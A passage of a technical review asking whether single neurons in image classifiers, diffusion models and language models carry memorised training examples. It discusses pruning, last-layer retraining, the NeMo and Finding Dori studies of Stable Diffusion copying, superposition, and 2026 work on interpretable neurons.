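where $\varepsilon_{\max}$ and $\varepsilon_{\min}$ are the frequencies of the most and least common features. Ignoring constants, with ten equally common features this guarantees one neuron in ten for each. If the rarest feature is half as common as the most common one, the guarantee drops to one in 10,000. At a tenth as common, it is one in $10^{100}$, which is no guarantee at all for a real network. The bound is also the same for common and rare features, so it doesn't prove that rare features get fewer neurons.

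Still, the theory makes it plausible that a handful of neurons carry a minority feature. Zeroing them would hurt performance on the examples that have the feature and have little effect on most others, as expected of critical neurons. But these neurons would hold the feature that one wants to keep.

In the theory, pruning hides the smallest neurons during training, which raises the loss on inputs with the rarest feature, and the update then strengthens that feature even in the hidden neurons. If the method hides a fraction $\alpha$ of the neurons, the extra growth per step is on the order of $\alpha/d$ for the rare feature and only $\alpha/d^2$ for the others, because an input with the rare feature seldom contains any other particular feature. The rare feature's guaranteed share of specialised neurons rises to about $1/d$, however rare the feature is. The proof assumes that the method hides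 only neurons for that feature.

Liao and colleagues also tested pruning on real images. On a version of CIFAR-100 whose largest class had 100 times as many images as its smallest, pruning raised accuracy from 47.1% to 54.9%. The accuracy gap between the most common fifth of classes and the rarest fifth fell from 7.1 to 4.4 points. On CIFAR-10 with the same imbalance, accuracy rose by seven points but the gap hardly changed, so pruning seems to have helped common classes about as much as rare ones.

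The theory fits a rare class better than it fits the Waterbirds dataset. Waterbirds appear in 23% of the training images and land backgrounds in 74%, so neither is rare, but only 1% of the images combine them. To classify a gull in a forest, a network needs to give enough weight to a feature for bills, which isn't a rare feature.

### Retraining only the last layer

In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) tested whether an ordinary network already has such a feature. They used DFR, the method that did better than FairDropout on Waterbirds. They froze every layer of an ordinarily trained ResNet-50 except the last, and trained a new last layer on equal numbers of images from each group. About 500 held-out images were enough to train the new layer for Waterbirds. The last layer only adds up 2,048 features with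 different weights, so replacing it can change how much a feature counts but can't create a new one.

They also tried two variations. In one, the new last layer learned from images that the network had already trained on. In the other, they left out the minority images while the network learned its features and brought them back only for the last layer. The table gives worst-group accuracy on new images:

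| Features learned from | Last layer learned from | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| All training images | The same images, unbalanced | 74.9% | 46.9% |
| All training images | Balanced held-out images | 92.9% | 88.3% |
| All training images | Balanced training images | 90.2% | 80.7% |
| Majority images only | The same images, unbalanced | 31.9% | 21.7% |
| Majority images only | Balanced training images | 89.9% | 89.0% |

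The last row is the strongest evidence that minority examples don't need their own features. The frozen layers were trained without any minority images, so they could not have memorised any, yet their features were good enough for about 90% accuracy on the worst group. Ordinary training had given those features too little weight.

In a related experiment, Kirichenko and colleagues pasted the birds onto plain grey. A network trained without minority images was 94% accurate on the worse of the two kinds of bird, compared with 38.4% on the worst group with the original backgrounds. They also found that a network's score for a picture was close to the sum of its scores for the bird alone and the background alone. This pattern would give minority images small margins even if the network stored no examples.

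Much of the Waterbirds result depends on what the network learned beforehand. The networks in the table started from weights trained on ImageNet, which includes many kinds of bird. ImageNet features with no further training on Waterbirds reached 88.7% with a new last layer. Without the ImageNet training, the same method reached only 53.9%. CelebA is a fairer test of what ordinary training on imbalanced data can produce, and a network that started from random weights still reached 85.0% there.

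In the CelebA column, accuracy was about eight points lower when the new last layer was trained on images the network had already fitted than when it was trained on held-out images. The network may have partly memorised the blond men in its training set, which would make their features look clearer than those of new blond men and mislead the new layer. If so, some of the memorisation is in earlier layers. But balancing the old images accounted for 34 of the 41 points gained, so underweighted features seem to have been the larger problem.

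### Later tests of last-layer retraining

Later work mostly supports the claim that ordinary networks already contain the features needed for minority examples. *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2022) uses last-layer retraining to show that the features ordinary networks learn are highly competitive with those of networks trained specifically to protect minority groups. However, in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) found that retraining on medical data could improve accuracy on the worst group, but the classifier remained susceptible to spurious correlations.

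Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, varied the number of minority images from 5% to 100% of the number of majority images, separately for ordinary training and for retraining. Retraining gave large gains only when its images were better balanced than the original training set, and it did harm when they were less balanced. This counts against one possible explanation for why retraining had sometimes seemed to help even when the held-out images were as unbalanced as the training set, which is that the old last layer had relied on memorised training images and any unseen images would correct it.

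They concluded that earlier gains came mainly from hidden rebalancing. The standard validation set for Waterbirds, for example, is more balanced than its training set. This suggests that underweighting, rather than memorisation, is the main cause of poor minority accuracy. The evidence is not decisive, because a last layer trained on unbalanced images would learn to favour the background again, which could hide a benefit from using unseen images.

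### Neurons that hold the background

You and colleagues make a second claim about small sets of neurons, which is that they hold spurious features. This is easy to confuse with the claim that they memorise minority examples, but the two lead to different predictions about what happens when someone zeroes a neuron:

| Images | The neuron stores particular waterbirds on land | The neuron responds to land backgrounds |
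|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds on land, training | Fewer correct | More correct |
| Waterbirds on land, new | Little change | More correct |
| Landbirds on land | Little change | Smaller margins and perhaps some errors |

In the ablation experiments, training accuracy on the minority groups nearly always fell, which fits storing examples one by one better than it fits a neuron that simply detects the background. But a network could also combine the background with another feature, such as a forest with a certain kind of bill, and losing the background neuron would then hurt the minority groups too.

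Zheng, Ye and Zhang (2025), in *NeuronTune*, show how one might look for neurons under the claim about spurious features. They work with the neurons that feed into the last layer:

1. Run held-out images through a trained network and record how strongly each neuron responds.
2. For each class, separate the images that the network gets wrong from those it gets right.
3. Subtract a neuron's median response to the correctly classified images from its median response to the misclassified ones.
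4. Zero every neuron for which the difference is positive in any class, and retrain the last layer with the classes balanced.

Suppose a neuron responds to forests. Its median response is 4 for the waterbirds that the network misclassifies, which are mostly on land, and 1 for the waterbirds that it classifies correctly, which are mostly on water. The method removes the neuron because the medians differ by 3. A neuron that stores one particular gull would respond weakly to almost every held-out image, so both medians would be close to zero and the method would remove it only by chance. The method is therefore unlikely to find neurons that store single examples, even if they exist.

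Zheng and colleagues zeroed selected neurons and retrained the last layer, reaching 92.2% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and 83.1% on CelebA. The same retraining without zeroing any neurons gave 82.7% and 53.9%, so removing neurons helped. When they chose the neurons using training images instead of held-out ones, worst-group accuracy fell to 78.0% and 58.5%. They suggest the network may have memorised patterns in the training images. The medians may also have been less reliable, because a network misclassifies few of the images it trained on.

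Zheng and colleagues expect most neurons to mix the background with features of the bird, and they don't try to tell the two apart, so the removed neurons are not purely spurious. In their linear model, zeroing neurons and retraining leaves the total weight on the spurious feature unchanged and moves the weight on the generalising feature closer to its ideal value. So even in this theory, accuracy improves because the network makes better use of a feature it already had.

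### Differences within a minority group

Some minority examples probably need more memorising than others. A network can learn to recognise a typical gull in a forest by its bill, but it may have to memorise an unusual bird. The usual measures of an example's difficulty don't separate these cases well, because they depend mostly on the background.

Fazla and Hashemi (2026) give a mathematical reason for this in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*. If the spurious feature is strong enough, their simplified network has a higher expected loss early in training on every minority example than on any majority example, however clear the generalising feature is. When the spurious feature agrees with the label in 95% of the examples, it only has to be about 1.1 times as strong as the generalising feature.

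To score the spurious and generalising features separately, they first train a network to rely more on the spurious feature, by giving more weight to examples that are already easy for it. They then train a second network to learn mainly what the first did not, correcting its output scores in much the same way as Bayat and colleagues. An example's average loss in the second network measures how hard its generalising feature is to learn. For the 100 Waterbirds images ranked hardest by this measure, the results agreed closely with scores from a network trained on birds without backgrounds.

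They use the scores to choose a small training set. With 10% of the Waterbirds images, worst-group accuracy was 91.9%, compared with 81.2% for the full set with balanced classes. But the method randomly picks examples that lack the spurious feature and uses the second score only to rank the rest, so the result doesn't show whether differences within a minority group matter. The gain may come mostly from balance, since the 240 minority images could fill half of a set of 479. Random selection with balanced groups did about as well, at 92.7%.

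Differences within a group could substantially affect the ablation results. If the 200 species in the original bird collection are about equally common, the three landbird species mislabelled as waterbirds make up about 6% of the waterbirds, or three or four of the 56 on land. When You and colleagues zeroed three channels, the network classified six fewer of the 56 correctly. If it had fitted the mislabelled birds, they could account for more than half of that loss, and the experiment would then also partly test how networks memorise wrong labels.

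## Whether a single neuron can be read as the carrier of an example

Suppose a network has memorised a picture of a meadowlark with the wrong label "waterbird", and zeroing one channel changes its prediction to "landbird". Saying that the channel carries that picture could mean at least four things, and a neuron can fit one of these descriptions without fitting the others.

### Four meanings of "carries"

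| Claim about the neuron | Experiment that would test it |
|---|---|
| Removing it breaks the prediction | Zero the neuron and check the example |
| It is enough on its own | Copy the neuron's response into a network that never saw the example, and check whether that network gives the memorised label |
| No other neuron would do | Look for other neurons, or other versions of the input, that lead to the same label once the neuron is off |
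| It does nothing else | Zero the neuron and check every other kind of image |

Ablation directly tests whether removing a neuron breaks the prediction. It can also show that the neuron has other functions, but it can't rule them out, because the neuron may matter for untested images. Ablation gives the least evidence about whether a neuron is enough on its own, since the rest of the network is still running during the test.

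Even the direct test can mislead about where a memory is. For example, suppose a network has learned to call a particular frog a truck. The ordinary evidence in the picture puts "frog" ahead by 4 points, but three neurons each add 1.5 points to "truck", which wins by 0.5. Zeroing any of the three changes the answer, so each looks like the carrier, although none could produce the wrong label alone. If each neuron adds 2.5 points instead, "truck" wins by 3.5. Zeroing any one neuron then leaves "truck" ahead by 1, so none looks like the carrier, even though each contributes more to the memory.

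Another weakness of searches for critical neurons is that they nearly always find some, because removing enough neurons will change almost any prediction. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, compare problems of this kind with a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Standard analysis picked out points in its brain that seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs, because the researchers had tested many points without correcting for the number of tests. According to the paper, several methods for explaining neural networks, including causal ones, can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. A search through thousands of channels for the one that most affects the prediction for a single picture is open to the same mistake, because the largest of thousands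 of effects will look impressive even if it arose by chance.

### More memories than channels

*Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?* reports an average of about five critical channels per image. If that average holds for all 5,000 mislabelled CIFAR-10 images, there are about 25,000 image-channel pairs, far more than the number of channels in a ResNet-9. Some channels must therefore be critical for more than one image, and how many images share a channel depends on the network's width.

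The paper does not report how many channels its ResNet-9 had, and networks with that name come in several widths. A common version has eight convolutional layers with 64, 128, 128, 128, 256, 512, 512 and 512 channels, or 2,240 in total, which gives an average of about 11 mislabelled images per channel. A narrower version in the documentation of the data-loading library FFCV has at least 1,152 channels, so its average would be at most 22. In the wider network, fewer than 9% of the image-channel pairings could involve a channel that is critical for only one mislabelled image.

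The combination of channels could still be unique to each image. There are about 470 trillion ways to choose five channels out of 2,240. If the sets were random, each image would share a channel with about 56 others, but would rarely share two with any of them. Removing one image's five channels would then leave those 56 images with four of their five critical channels. In the language model trained on Wikipedia with memorization sinks, many articles likewise share each sink, but every article has its own combination.

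Counting shows that memorised examples must share channels with one another, but not that they share them with generalising features, which matters more for removal. Correctly labelled images took 15.7 channel removals each on average, so the 45,000 of them would make about 700,000 image-channel pairings, or 315 per channel. If these were spread evenly, every channel that helped to fit a wrong label would also be critical for hundreds of correctly labelled images. But correct predictions might depend mostly on the same few hundred channels, leaving the others free for wrong labels. One could then delete all the memorised wrong labels together, even though no channel belonged to any one of them. The search found critical channels for both kinds of image in much the same layers, but they may or may not have been the same channels.

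The number of channels is less of a constraint for minority groups. A ResNet-50 has more than 22,000 channels and Waterbirds has 240 minority training images, so each image could have five channels of its own. But You and colleagues trace the minority groups to about three channels. Judging by the gap between training and test accuracy, their network had memorised around 29 minority images. Even if those three channels stored all 29 images and did nothing else, each would store about ten.

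### Copied images and the neurons that trigger them

The most striking evidence that single neurons can carry examples comes from image generators. Stable Diffusion v1.4, which makes pictures from written prompts, copies some of its training images almost exactly when given their original captions. It starts from random noise and removes a little at each step, guided by the prompt. Different starting noise normally leads to a different picture, but a memorised prompt leads to nearly the same picture every time.

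Hintersdorf, Struppek and colleagues (2024), in *Finding NeMo*, studied 500 memorised prompts. They looked for neurons in the value layers of cross-attention, which are part of the route by which the prompt guides the picture. Their method, NeMo, works as follows:

1. Record how strongly each neuron responds to ordinary prompts.
2. For a memorised prompt, switch off every neuron whose response is more than five standard deviations from its usual level. If the model is still copying, lower this threshold and add the most active neurons in each layer, until it stops.
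3. Switch the neurons back on, first one layer at a time and then one neuron at a time. Keep off only those whose return restarts the copying.

A quick test for copying compares the model's first denoising step across ten different noise samples. If the steps are more alike than they normally are for ordinary prompts, the prompt counts as memorised.

For prompts that reproduce a whole training image, turning off a median of four neurons was enough to suppress the copy. Five or fewer neurons were enough for two thirds of these prompts, and a single neuron was enough for 28. Turning the neurons off lowered the typical similarity to the training image from 0.83 to 0.09, on a scale where identical images score 1. Prompts that reproduce only a layout or an object took a median of 21 neurons, and about a third of them took 50 or more.

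Hintersdorf and colleagues also ran the control missing from the Waterbirds experiments. When they switched off the same number of random neurons in the same layers, the similarity fell only to 0.80, so the copying did not stop just because some neurons were off. Pictures for ordinary prompts kept their quality with up to 750 of the memorisation neurons off.

For the 28 prompts where the search kept only one neuron, removing that neuron breaks the copying. Where it kept four, it kept each one because switching it back on with the others still off restarted the copying, so removing only one of the four would probably have changed little.

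These neurons also aren't specific to single images. Two neurons in the first value layer account for 17% of the prompts that produce whole copies. One is associated with pictures of people and the other with podcast covers, so they look more like neurons for kinds of pictures.

These neurons are also too small to hold the pictures. Each has 768 weights, whereas a 512 by 512 pixel image in three colours consists of 786,432 numbers. Hintersdorf and colleagues say that the neurons trigger the copying and that other parts of the model carry it out.

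### Bringing the deleted images back

All five NeMo researchers later took part in a study that challenged the idea that memories are local. In *Finding Dori*, Kowalczuk, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2026) tested whether a pruned model could still produce the images that pruning was supposed to have removed. They adjusted the numerical form of the original caption over 50 steps, each making the pruned model more likely to produce the training image. An image counted as still memorised if at least one of ten generated pictures was a close copy.

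They did this for NeMo and for Wanda, a method that prunes individual weights in a different type of layer. The table gives the share of images that each pruned model could still copy:

| Model and pruning method | With the original captions | With the adjusted inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion v1.4, NeMo | 20% | 99% |
| Stable Diffusion v1.4, Wanda | 0% | 72% |
| Stable Diffusion v2.0, NeMo | 6% | 100% |
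| Stable Diffusion v2.0, Wanda | 0% | 53% |

An adjusted input might itself describe the image in enough detail for any model to draw it, so Kowalczuk and colleagues checked for this using images that the model had not memorised. After 50 steps, the model could copy at most 2% of them, and copying an arbitrary image reliably took more than 500 steps. After NeMo, a single step brought back 73% of the memorised images, so the pruned model evidently still contained them.

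They then made 100 triggers for one memorised image, starting each from random numbers. All 100 produced the image, although the triggers remained widely scattered. Their activations in the model differed from one another about as much as the activations for captions of different memorised images did.

Finally, they ran the pruning methods on each trigger to see whether each method selected the same weights for different triggers. They measured overlap as the number of weights in both selections divided by the number in either. If two selections have four weights each and share three, the overlap is 3/5, or 0.6. NeMo places most of its neurons in the first layer, where the overlap was about 0.6 between triggers for the same image and similar between captions of different images. With Wanda, the overlap was below 0.6 in most layers. NeMo's overlap was above 0.8 in the later layers, but this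 means little because a layer where the method selects nothing counts as full agreement.

An overlap of 0.6 is not small, and the neurons that NeMo finds are clearly not random. But a different image gives just as much overlap, which is a problem for the idea that a neuron carries a particular example. Shared neurons like the one for people would produce this pattern. However, the comparison depends on artificial triggers for a single image, which may take routes through the model that no real caption would.

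These results distinguish two of the meanings of "carries". A neuron can be necessary for a caption to produce an image even though the model can still produce the image without that neuron.

Kowalczuk and colleagues removed the images by adjusting all of the model's weights. They repeatedly searched for new triggers and trained the model to respond with similar pictures that were not copies. After five epochs, triggers could bring back only 2% of the images, and the quality of other pictures was slightly better than before. Pruning ten times as many weights with Wanda also removed the images, but it substantially damaged the model. So further training may remove memories from an ordinarily trained model even when deletion cannot do so cleanly.

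An image classifier only has to store a label, which takes far less room than a picture, so a few neurons could hold more of what it needs. But here too, the neurons that trigger a memory could be different from those that store it. Zeroing a channel might stop a network from giving one exact photograph of a meadowlark the wrong label it had memorised, while a cropped or mirrored copy still got that label. The ResNet-9 search tested for this only mildly, by averaging over noisy copies of each image.

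### What earlier work measured

Researchers had linked memorisation to single neurons well before these studies. In *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018), Morcos, Barrett and colleagues trained image networks on data with different shares of random labels, then deleted neurons in random order. The more random labels a network had memorised, the sooner its training accuracy fell.

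This is good evidence that memorising makes networks fragile, but a fragile memory doesn't have to be stored in a single neuron. Deleting a random 5% of the neurons would leave a prediction intact 95% of the time if it depended on one neuron, but only about 8% of the time if it needed all of 50 neurons. Spreading a memory over many neurons can make it more fragile, unless some of them can act as backups.

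Morcos and colleagues also measured how selective each neuron was for a class:

$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{-\max}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{-\max}}$$

Here $\mu_{\max}$ is the neuron's average response to the class it responds to most, and $\mu_{-\max}$ is its average response to all the others. A neuron with averages of 9 and 1 scores 0.8. They found that a neuron's selectivity poorly predicted how much accuracy the network lost when they deleted that neuron. So a channel that responds almost only to meadowlarks may make little difference to how the network classifies them.

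This is a reason to be cautious about a more recent measure, which is used to find units that respond to single training images. Wang, Dziedzic and colleagues (2024) applied it to image networks trained without labels in *Localizing Memorization in SSL Vision Encoders*. A significant fraction of the units were highly sensitive to individual images, and atypical images had the strongest effect. In networks trained with labels, like those in the Waterbirds experiments, units were sensitive to whole classes instead. The measure uses only the units' responses, so it can't show whether the network's memory of an image depends on them.

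Wang and colleagues also compared networks trained with and without particular images, layer by layer. In a ResNet-9 trained without labels, the memorisation score of the 50 most memorised images rose from 0.14 after the first layer to 0.82 after the eighth. No layer after the first added more than 0.12, so memorisation of even the most atypical images was spread across the layers.

### Storing five examples in two neurons

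A toy model from Anthropic shows how a network can store examples without dedicating a neuron to any of them. In *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent* (2023), Henighan, Carter and colleagues trained small networks to compress inputs with many features into a few hidden neurons, sometimes only two, and then reconstruct the inputs. Networks trained on a large dataset stored features that many inputs shared, while those trained on a very small one stored the individual examples, spaced evenly like the corners of a regular polygon. Researchers call it superposition when a network stores more items than it has neurons in this way.

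With five examples and two neurons, the hidden values would look like this:

| Example | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| B | 0.31 | 0.95 |
| C | −0.81 | 0.59 |
| D | −0.81 | −0.59 |
| E | 0.31 | −0.95 |

To check for B, the network multiplies each current value by B's corresponding value and adds the products. B scores 1, A and C score 0.31, and D and E score −0.81, so a threshold slightly above 0.31 picks out B alone.

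Zeroing neuron 1 removes A completely. C scores 0.56 as B and only 0.35 as itself, so the network mistakes C for B, and it mistakes D for E in the same way. B and E still score highest as themselves. In an ablation experiment, neuron 1 would therefore count as critical for A, C and D, although it helps to encode all five examples.

Rotating the pentagon by 90 degrees would leave the toy network's output the same, but neuron 1 would then be critical for a different set of examples. Which neuron carries an example in this model therefore depends on the rotation. Real classifiers, unlike the toy network, apply a nonlinear function to each neuron separately, so researchers can't rotate the hidden values without changing the output. Single neurons may well be more meaningful in those classifiers.

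### The 2026 case for neurons

Several studies from 2026 suggest that many researchers gave up on studying single neurons too early, at least in language models. Because of superposition, they had switched to training sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that re-express a model's activations as a larger set of features. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons in the feed-forward layers are as sparse a basis as features from sparse autoencoders.

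In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately and calls them its two poles. In a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2 to 4% were not yet understood. These figures depend on the threshold for weak activations and on what counts as a single job.

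Cammarata argues that researchers misread the original evidence for superposition, which came from the image network InceptionV1. Almost no neurons in its last layer were interpretable. After ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same size and training data, 99 to 100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. In smaller versions of the network, neurons covered broader concepts, such as many kinds of car, and did not combine unrelated ones. He thinks most neurons that seem to have several functions began with one and expanded from it. For example, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then the phrase "do it yourself".

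In the technical companion *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested what neurons do in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Zeroing the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations in its experts on each pass raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. Most neurons had one role, or one that mattered far more than the rest, though some had several unrelated roles. Written descriptions of the neurons could be used to predict with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would fire on a passage, in comparison with random text.

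In the reply *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need on each token to stay within the same 2.9% rise in loss. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number of neurons rose about twentyfold. Each neuron might still be easy to describe, but explaining a single prediction would involve many more of them.

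In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) at Anthropic examined both what makes neurons fire and what they add to a model's output. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. They also switched neurons off to see how models recall facts. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact.

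### One concept and one training example

These studies examine whether people can describe what a neuron means, which is a different question from whether it holds a particular training example. Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that helps the model produce the name "John" in two very different settings. One is a question about who wrote the last of the four Gospels, and the other concerns John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool. The neuron's output is easy to interpret. If zeroing the neuron stopped the model from producing the tool's name, someone could conclude that it carries that fact, but it also contributes to the answer about the Gospel and perhaps to many others.

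If nearly all neurons have one main concept, and that concept appears in many training texts, fewer neurons are left that could each be reserved for one example. That is some evidence against single-example neurons in large language models. But Qwen3-32B has 64 layers with 25,600 feed-forward neurons each, or about 3.3 million poles at two per neuron, so the 2 to 4% that Cammarata does not yet understand would still be between 65,000 and 130,000 poles.

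Memories could also be in the weak activations, and average loss is a poor way to detect them. If a model's average loss is 2.0, a rise of 2.9% is 0.058. That whole rise could come from one token in a hundred, if the model's probability for the right answer on those tokens fell from 90% to about 0.3%. Zeroing the weak activations might therefore erase many rare memories while raising average loss only slightly. Tigges and colleagues describe a neuron for Colorado that has a rare second role for tornadoes, which a summary of the neuron's main role would leave out.

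The Anthropic toy model suggests that the amount of data matters too. It stored examples when it had few of them and features when it had many. Language models train on enormous amounts of text, so their neurons may well stand mostly for concepts. Waterbirds has only 4,795 training images, which makes storing examples more plausible, although networks trained on it have usually already learned features from ImageNet.

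Readable neurons may still help to show whether a removal has worked. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examined language models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the methods appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it, as pruning had hidden the copied images in Stable Diffusion. Looking at the neurons helped to show how the methods hid it.

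A neuron that represents one clear concept may be the most misleading candidate for the carrier of a minority example. For instance, a channel that detects gulls' bills could be critical for several training pictures of gulls in forests. Someone who took it for the carrier of those pictures and deleted it would remove the generalising feature that the network needs for new ones.
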